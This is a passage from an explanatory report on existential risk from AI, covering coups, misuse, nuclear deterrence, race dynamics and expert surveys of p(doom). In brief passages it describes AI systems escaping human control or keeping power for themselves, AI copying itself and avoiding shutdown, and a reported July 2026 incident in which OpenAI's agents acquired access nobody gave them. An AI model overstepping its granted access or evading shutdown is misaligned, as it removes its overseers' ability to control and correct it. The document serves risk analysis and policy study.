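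Plotters would probably be most vulnerable while preparing the coup. Until AI replaces the staff, people do the training, testing and purchasing, and any of them might notice and object. The plotters would also have to trust AI systems whose loyalty they might be unable to check, and a misaligned system could keep the power for itself.

Whether such a coup would be an existential catastrophe depends on how long the regime lasted. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a definition of disempowerment in terms of human influence does not specify how people share that influence. Some humans would still be in control under a dictator, but a permanent world dictatorship could destroy most of humanity's prospects. Past dictatorships have ended when rulers died, supporters deserted, citizens revolted or foreign armies invaded. AI could make desertion and revolt much less effective and carry on a dead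 ruler's policies. Foreign rivals would remain unless one state could dominate all the others.

### Destructive misuse

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, experts generally fear that catastrophe could come from losing control of extremely powerful AI or from people turning it into a weapon. An attacker might be a state, a terrorist group or one person. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a direct path, in which a malicious actor uses a capable model to carry out an attack more effectively. Most of the concern is about biological weapons, because a disease can spread far beyond where someone releases it.

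To cause mass death with a biological weapon, someone must want to do so, have the knowledge, materials and practical skill to make a weapon that works, and get past public-health defences. AI helps most with the knowledge. As of September 2025, Chin knew of no credible claim that AI models had suggested previously unknown routes to biological weapons, so their main contribution would have been to help more people follow known ones. That could still matter a great deal, because few of the people who might want to cause such harm have had the expertise.

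Chin counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves, for example, several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The threshold for an existential catastrophe is much higher. An attack that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive, and would be existential only if those survivors died out or could never rebuild.

The risk of a civilisation-scale attack can be much higher than the existential risk it creates. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard of such an attack is 1% a year. The chance of at least one over 30 years is then 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. If humanity had a 99% chance of avoiding every existential outcome after such an attack, the existential risk would be about 0.26%. If that chance were 90%, the risk would be about 2.6%. The existential estimate therefore depends heavily on the chance of recovering from a disaster larger than any on record,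 and there is very little evidence about that chance.

Cyberattacks alone are even less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. An attack on power grids, hospitals or banks could kill many people indirectly, but it would leave most tools, buildings and knowledge intact, and engineers could start repairs. It could do more lasting harm by provoking a war between nuclear powers, or by hitting a society with little capacity left to cope.

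Misuse does not require superintelligence, and it gets easier as capable AI spreads. A company can monitor the users of a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Axios notes that some powerful models are already free to download, and that a RAND report lists nine ways to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. Defenders can also use AI, for example to detect outbreaks sooner. If defenders improve faster than attackers, the yearly risk could fall even as the number of potential attackers grows.

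### Decisive and accumulative risk

Gradual disempowerment could happen without a disaster, while misuse could cause a sudden one. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* focuses mainly on the accumulative hypothesis, in which harms from many AI systems add up until a trigger causes a sudden and permanent collapse. It contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which superintelligence causes the catastrophe abruptly.

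Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Fake content and constant surveillance have destroyed much of people's trust in institutions and in each other. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

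The trigger in such a scenario need not be unusually large. Suppose a society suffers one severe shock every ten years. If each shock has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing permanent collapse, the risk over 50 years is about 0.5%. If accumulated damage raises that chance to one in 20, the risk is about 23%, even though the shocks are no worse. Almost all of the risk in this example comes from the society's fragility, which people might never think of as an existential problem.

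One objection is that humanity has survived and recovered from earlier collapses of civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it is weaker evidence that the collapse would be permanent, and the world did recover from COVID-19. Jedlička's criticism applies here too, because feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario makes each problem worse, while public opposition and reform achieve little.

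Kasirzadeh suggests preventing decisive catastrophes through central, international oversight of the most advanced AI, and accumulative ones through a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. Regulators who checked only whether each AI system was safe on its own would miss harm that many systems cause together.

### What longer timelines would change

| Route | Needs a sudden arrival of superintelligence? | Effect of slower progress | Weakest link |
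|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | No | More time to respond, but less alarm | Everyone loses power for good |
| Coup by replacing staff or hidden loyalty | No | More time for safeguards, and for plotters | Nobody stops the preparations |
| Coup through exclusive access | Mostly | Rivals can catch up | The lead is large enough and lasts |
| Destructive misuse | No | More years of exposure, but perhaps better defences | Survivors never recover |
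| Accumulative collapse | No | More time for damage to build up or for repairs | The collapse is permanent |

Slower AI progress would help most against a coup through exclusive access to advanced AI. For the other routes to catastrophe, its value depends on what people do with the extra time. A country would be much safer if it used an extra 20 years to spread ownership of AI, write limits on military AI into law and strengthen public health, but it would be in more danger than before if it used them to automate its army under a single commander.

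Longer timelines can increase the total risk from misuse. If the chance of a civilisation-scale attack is a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one rises from 10% over ten years to 33% over 40. Someone certain that superintelligence will never arrive would still need to estimate the risk of people misusing weaker AI.

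## Whether superintelligence could overturn the balance of power between states

Foreign governments with their own AI and nuclear weapons could keep a dictatorship from spreading worldwide, unless superintelligence gave one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Even if such a lead is impossible, governments that believe it is possible might start a nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining it, or build superintelligence before anyone can control it.

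### What domination would require

A state has a decisive advantage if it can disarm or overthrow other governments, or dictate terms to them on matters they would otherwise fight over, without suffering more harm than it is willing to accept. Having the largest economy or the best army is not enough. Superior conventional forces might achieve this against most countries, but nine countries have nuclear weapons and are much harder to dominate.

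The political scientist James Fearon explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American think tank RAND. Nuclear weapons let a government destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, about 7% as many people as the United States, and thousands fewer warheads. Yet the United States cannot safely invade North Korea and has not been able to make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

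### Ways to escape nuclear retaliation

A state could escape retaliation by destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. AI might help by combining data from many sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers. Fearon thinks such an attack would still be too complicated to rely on, because thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, and nobody could rehearse it. If a country has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To raise that to 95%, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance against each launcher. The defender could also add decoys, or move submarines to large lakes that enemy ships cannot reach.

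Missile defence would have to be nearly perfect too, since a few warheads could destroy several cities. Rivals could respond with missiles that change course unpredictably. If those failed, they could smuggle small nuclear devices into the defended country, as criminals smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

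A cyber attack is harder to dismiss. A single flaw could disable many weapons at once, so having many launchers would give less protection, and the attacker would not need to build new sensors or interceptors. Fearon replies that governments already keep their nuclear systems partly disconnected from outside networks, and that they could disconnect them more thoroughly and check orders against paper code tables. An attacker who cut a rival's communications would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored the links. Fearon expects these defenses to hold, but he cannot show that every such system would be secure against an attacker much cleverer than its designers.

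Economic growth would not stop a nuclear missile, and Fearon concludes that even enormous growth would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. He is convincing about conquest, but a state with most of the world's industry might not need to conquer anyone. It could claim resources at sea or in space and win over other countries with money and technology. Few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over any one of these steps. Nuclear weapons protect a government best when its survival is clearly at stake, and a rival that outgrew it might never clearly threaten its survival.

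Countermeasures also take time. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces that have not yet adapted, and that the arms race to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous. But new sensors and interceptors take time to build too, so slow production protects both sides. In the worst case, a state's AI makes several years of progress in a few months and finds weaknesses the state can exploit with its existing equipment. Even then, its leaders would be risking their own cities on a calculation they could not test. Fearon admits he has no answer to AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he considers such powers fanciful.

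### Whether a lead would last

Rivals might also steal the leader's technology, and Rendall and colleagues report the view that such espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agrees with Christiano that AI companies have poor security. In the RAND collection, he expects other states to remain close behind the United States, limited mainly by how much computing power they have.

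A rival that steals a copy of a model does not get the chips it runs on. If the rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run about a tenth as many copies. During an intelligence explosion, a stolen model might also be out of date within months, so the rival would have to keep stealing newer ones. Espionage would therefore shorten a lead, but it would erase it only if the rival had comparable computing power.

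The hope of stealing technology could make war less likely. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, suggests that China might let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and try to use it better. A government with that plan would have little reason to attack American data centres.

All these arguments assume that people can foresee roughly what superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues warn that humans who ask whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon objects that if superintelligence might have any ability the laws of physics allow, nothing could protect against it, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all research on it at once. Racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

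Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare is a real danger. This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain, but it does not show how likely he is to be wrong. It also weakens the case for racing, because a government that cannot foresee how superintelligence would affect its enemies cannot foresee how it would be affected itself.

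### Why a false belief could be enough

Leaders act on what they believe about AI, which may be wrong. The political scientist Robert Jervis described how this can go badly in the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. With AI, it could develop as follows:

1. A government supports more capable AI, perhaps mainly for its economy.
2. A rival cannot tell what the AI is for or how good it is. Satellites can count missile silos, but much of the progress in AI consists of data and code.
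3. The rival assumes the worst and speeds up its own programme.
4. The first government sees this as evidence of hostile plans and speeds up in turn.
5. In a crisis, each side fears that the other is about to disarm it, so each has a reason to attack first.

A war could start even if neither government wants one. Fearon thinks a planned surprise attack is unlikely and that mutual fear in a crisis is a more realistic danger. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker nuclear power might let machines decide when to launch, so that a first strike could not prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than leaders can intervene.

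Uncertainty can discourage attacks too. If both sides' AI is good at breaking into military systems, commanders can't be sure that their own weapons will work. Fearon thinks this could make peace slightly more likely, because complicated operations would become riskier to start. This would do little to reassure a government that thought only its own systems were compromised.

### When leaders might strike first

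A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be in a worse position later. If one country is gaining power quickly, its rival might accept a settlement that reflects their present strength, but the growing country can't easily prove that it will keep to the settlement once it is stronger. The rival may then prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war for this reason.

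Such an attack on an AI programme might not look like a conventional war. Mueller lists missile strikes on data centres, chip factories and power stations, but also cyber attacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers. A state that already had AGI might use the same methods to keep others from catching up.

Uncertain timing affects the decision through the hazard rate. In an invented example, a government thinks that domination by its rival would cost it 100, and that a preventive war would cost 20 and be certain to remove the danger. Each month, there is a chance h that the rival gains a decisive advantage, and a 4% chance that the danger passes without war because the programme stalls or the two sides reach an agreement. Striking now costs 20. Waiting a month and then striking if necessary costs, on average,

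100h + 20 × (1 − h − 0.04).

Waiting is better as long as h is below 1% a month. The loss from waiting is 19.6 if h is 0.5% and 23.2 if h is 5%. A government that expected its rival to need at least another ten years could therefore wait, but news that the rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly could change that decision within weeks. If leaders only know that the date is uncertain, they have some reason to fear that each month of waiting will be one too many, but no clear deadline for attacking.

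The example makes war look more attractive than it would be between nuclear powers. If the loss from war were 80 instead of 20, the government would wait until h passed 16% a month. A real attack might also fail, or only delay the rival by a year or two.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that states would strike. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that an explosion would be hard to recognise while it was happening, so a government could start a war over a false alarm. Taiwan's chip factories and China's claim to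 the island make the situation more dangerous.

### The three risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues see three risks in an American race against China to build superintelligence. The United States could lose, since at most one side can win. The race could also cause a war in the ways just described. Earlier arms races carried both risks, but in this one humans could also lose control of superintelligence, whoever built it.

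A race makes that outcome more likely because unsafe AGI is faster and easier to build than safe AGI, and because competitors have more reason to keep secrets and find it harder to work together on shared problems. The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

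Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could make AI safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on alignment and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack before the United States finished, and that the American government would actually use its lead for safety. Leaders who think that coming second means subjugation will also be reluctant to give up any of their lead, and they can never be sure how large it is.

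It is not clear that the United States and China are racing yet. AI is surrounded by much less secrecy than early nuclear weapons were, and the United States has relaxed some restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. But President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel forced to race if enough Americans insist that it is already racing.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

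In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a way to discourage such a race. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. A state that sought dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps first by cyber attack and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. If every major power expected this, none would gain much by seeking dominance.

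Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that without such a restraint officials could come to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that a threat to attack a rival's AI program is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

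These objections show how deterrence by sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack has plainly happened, but it has to sabotage a rival's project before the project succeeds, which means recognising it in time. A state that thought its rivals would be slow to notice might hide its work and go faster. Threats of minor sabotage are more credible, but minor sabotage may only delay a project, and Mueller points out that a victim cannot easily deter attacks when it does not know who carried them out.

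The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* rejects the nuclear comparison altogether. It argues that the first state to build AGI would gain so much that each side would rather release an unsafe system than let the other release one first. This follows only if the advantage is that large, or if leaders think it is. Fearon's arguments are a reason to doubt that it is that large, and officials who accepted them would have less reason to risk releasing an unsafe system.

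In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States should make the AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AGI race or slow it. This would be useful whether AGI comes early or late, but it would help less against an AI that escaped its developers' control.

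### Whether faster AI could steady relations

In the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a quick and fairly open path to AGI could be safer than a slow one. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments know something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when each was deeply uncertain about the other. A shorter period of uncertainty would leave fewer chances for similar crises.

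Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent wars once it exists. It could simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and help leaders predict how an opponent would probably interpret their actions. If rival governments used similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other. She accepts that AI could also reinforce governments' mistakes if they trusted it too much.

Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to observe one another's progress, for example through published test results and estimates of computing power. Brundage thinks competition already makes companies cut corners, and a faster race would give them less time for testing and more reason for secrecy. Even METR could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic. Openness would reduce the uncertainty Kreps describes however fast development went, but going faster without it would only give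 leaders less time to find out what was happening. Her case therefore supports openness much more strongly than it supports going faster.

### A game about whether to start

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses a simple game to examine the claim that each side has to go ahead because the other will. Two parties, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gets a benefit of 1, but each start causes an expected damage of r to each party. If the damage adds up, each party gets 1 − 2r when both start. When only one starts, it gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0.

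The table shows what one party, "you", would get:

| Damage per start (r) | Both start | Only you start | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1.5, damage does not add up | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When damage adds up, starting changes your own result by 1 − r whatever the other party does, so it pays to start if r is below 1. If both parties start, both end up worse off than if neither had when r is above 0.5. When r is between 0.5 and 1, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. If r is 0.25, both gain by starting. If r is 1.5, starting is a mistake even for a party that cares only about itself. Abraham, Kavner and Moon apply the prisoner's dilemma to the race between states in *A Prisoner's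 Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

The last row covers a different kind of danger, in which recursive self-improvement either always ends humanity or never does, and nobody knows which. A second start then adds no risk. If one party has started, the other does better by starting too, since −0.5 is better than −1.5. But if one holds back, the other does better by holding back as well. Both starting and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each party expects the other to do.

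Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light large candles if living there alone, but each might do so after seeing the other's candles burning. They could fall into this by habit if they had always lit small candles without harm. Conitzer thinks AI developers may be in a similar position, because they are used to everyone pressing ahead with less dangerous systems.

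The model has no extra penalty for being left behind, which is what a government worried about a decisive advantage fears most. Suppose a party loses a further 1 if it holds back while the other starts. With r at 1.5 and damage adding up, it would get −2.5 instead of −1.5, which is worse than the −2 from starting too. Holding back is then no longer best for a party unless it expects the other to hold back as well. Fear of domination can therefore make both sides start something that neither would start if it expected the other to hold back, even if domination is impossible.

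This also means neither side would have to sacrifice its own interests to stay out. Each would need good evidence that the other was staying out, which is easier to arrange than restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating. Root (2026) similarly finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding shared existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Both results hold only if the two sides believe the danger is large. Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the danger well enough to give r a value, and a government that thought r was 0.25 would go ahead.

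### What American practitioners believe

Much depends on what officials believe. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They sent 350 invitations and collected answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. Respondents answered more than 70 questions on threats, timelines, warfare and policy, with optional sections for specialists.

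| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| AI's effect on the risk of escalation between the US and China | 54% increase, 7% reduction, 27% uncertain |
| AI's effect on conflict | 23% new great-power conflict, 19% more regional wars, 15% no significant change, 32% unsure |
| Agreements to limit AI-enabled weapons | 61% in favour, 10% against, 17% uncertain |
| Decisions to use nuclear weapons | 96% say that humans must make them |
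| Speed of AI development against safety | 29% favour speed, 32% favour safety, 38% want a balance |
| AI's effect on nuclear deterrence or stability (42 specialists) | 76% expect some effect, 12% no significant change |

The respondents' main worry about military AI was that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could handle, and 62% placed this among their top three concerns. Among the 42 who answered the nuclear section, 62% put mistaken or ambiguous AI warnings and recommendations in their top three risks. In written answers, they feared accidental nuclear war more than a deliberate strike. This is closer to Fearon's view of the danger than to the idea of a planned disarming attack, though the published results do not include how many thought such an attack could work.

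The median forecast was 2032 for AGI and 2038 for superintelligence, though 20 respondents thought the step from AGI to superintelligence would never happen. The median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%. About a quarter of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%.

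The best-known result is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues could make this comparison only for the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. The 61% is therefore about 34 people, less than a third of the whole sample. Of the 56, 45% put the risk above their limit, 16% in the same range, and 39% below.

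The survey probably overstates concern among American officials in general. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional networks and by asking participants to suggest others, which tends to attract those already interested in AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. But participants answered before the public learned of the July attack by OpenAI's agents, and concern may have grown since. The results show that many Americans close to these decisions take the danger seriously, but no Chinese officials took part, and a government deciding whether to hold back would also need to know what its rival believed.

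## What experts believe about the risk and why they disagree

Experts' estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, often called p(doom), cover almost the whole possible range. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the probability at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Surveys show how common the views in between are, but they differ in the questions used and the groups of people surveyed.

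### Surveys of AI researchers

The most often quoted figure, 5%, comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published in one of six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 took part. The main question on extinction was how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

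The survey question covered both extinction and permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, but newspapers reported the result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Researchers also disagreed about the probability, and about one in twenty put it at 70% or more. The survey was done before there were useful AI agents.

In their survey *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, their team at University College London invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take part, and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

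| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

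The 3% result is compatible with a median estimate of 5%. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and mass unemployment a 60% chance could sensibly name unemployment. A person who wrote "malicious use" may also have been thinking of an engineered pandemic. The 3% is good evidence that few researchers thought of extinction first in mid-2024, but we can infer little from it about how likely they thought extinction was.

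People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT surveyed a broader group of 272 AI risk experts from industry, academia, government and the community (University of Queensland, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes*, 2026). According to MIT Sloan, these experts judged catastrophic risks from AI to be far above the standard thresholds for tolerable risk. Regulators of dangerous industries usually set such thresholds well below 1%, so an expert could share this judgment and still have a p(doom) below 5%.

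In the most recent survey of AI researchers, which concerned policy, more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, November 2026). Opinion may have changed less than it seems. Of the 111 AI experts in Field's survey, published in January 2025, 42% wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon" and 7% did not ever want it. The two surveys asked different questions, though, and a person could want to slow down whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

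### The forecasting tournament and its follow-up

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity and earned rewards for arguments that persuaded others. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, but months of discussion hardly changed either group's view of the extinction risk.

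One possible explanation was that the participants had too little time. Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had never seen the arguments about AI before and had to deal with a dozen other questions at once. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all subject experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement.

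The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 had barely converged. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

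Even the fall to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how much a fairly good crux can do. Suppose a concerned person starts at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of the answer "yes". A "yes" would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two average out to the starting estimate:

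0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would change their minds. If years passed without one, the concerned group would worry less. But the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Learning how AI affects the economy in the next few years, a major topic of public debate, would do little to change either group's view of the risk.

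In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out an attack in which they acquired access that nobody had given them. This was the kind of demonstration the sceptics wanted, but it did not clearly meet their full condition because the agents did not try to persist beyond the test.

The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the median sceptic putting the chance at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%. But they differed greatly about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

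Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a severe outcome from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. Part of this agreement comes from the longer period and part from a wider definition, which included a halving of the population and very low human well-being. Four disagreements remained:

- how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
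- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for a very advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The sceptics did not consider the risk negligible. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The 0.12% also refers to a very narrow event. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that kept the population under a million, or the world economy under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and fairly rich would not count, so a sceptic could give AI a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and a much higher chance of taking over.

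| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 11 concerned participants | 2023 | Extinction or near-permanent collapse by 2100 | 20% |
| 11 sceptics | 2023 | Extinction or near-permanent collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
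| 59 people at an AI safety summit | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

### What researchers said in public in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to make slowing automated AI research possible. They warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, but gave no probability.

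In September, Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence, according to *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed the warning and put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Common Dreams reports that Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed with Coxon and said that many people in the field think their own work could kill everyone.

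Later that month, Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, released video testimonials from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* covers the testimonials of Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies and is now chief scientist of the non-profit Resolution. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave his estimate in an online discussion of the February survey.

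| Person | Event | Period | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Disaster from superintelligence | None stated | None stated | The industry keeps rushing |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Above 10% | AI keeps advancing; he considers the risk from present models low |
| Irving | Catastrophe from AI | None stated | None, but rising "pretty fast" | None stated |
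| Nanda | Human extinction | None stated | At least 10% | None stated |
| Shlegeris | AI takeover | Next ten years | About 35% | None stated |
| LeCun | Existential catastrophe | None stated | Effectively zero | None stated |

Shlegeris and Hubinger may nearly agree, though Shlegeris seems far more worried. Shlegeris said he mostly shared Ryan Greenblatt's view that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within the following 300 years. Combined with a 35% chance of takeover, that puts the chance of extinction by this route at about 9%. Nanda is about as worried as Hubinger if his figure covers the next ten years, but he may be much less worried if it covers the next few centuries. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano, whose odds of a takeover are among the most specific, also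 spoke in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Marketing is a poor explanation for someone giving up a job at an AI company, though some people suspect that these companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. The employees in Palisade's videos also said their concerns were sincere. Their statements are good evidence that some researchers with inside knowledge take the risk very seriously, but almost no evidence of how many do, because Palisade collected testimonials from people who were already worried.

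There are stronger arguments for LeCun's position than its isolation in the table suggests. He and Zador have argued that AI need not have any drive for dominance, and he has long maintained that today's language models lack much of what human-level intelligence requires. A very low estimate also doesn't require certainty on any one point. Someone who gives each of the five links in the chain argument a 25% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, gets 0.25^5, or about 0.1%. The first link is the weakest part of this position in 2026, because it has become much harder to give superintelligence only a 25% chance of ever arriving. Raising only that link to 90% gives about 0.35%, which is still well below what most AI researchers estimated in 2023.

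### How wording changes the answer

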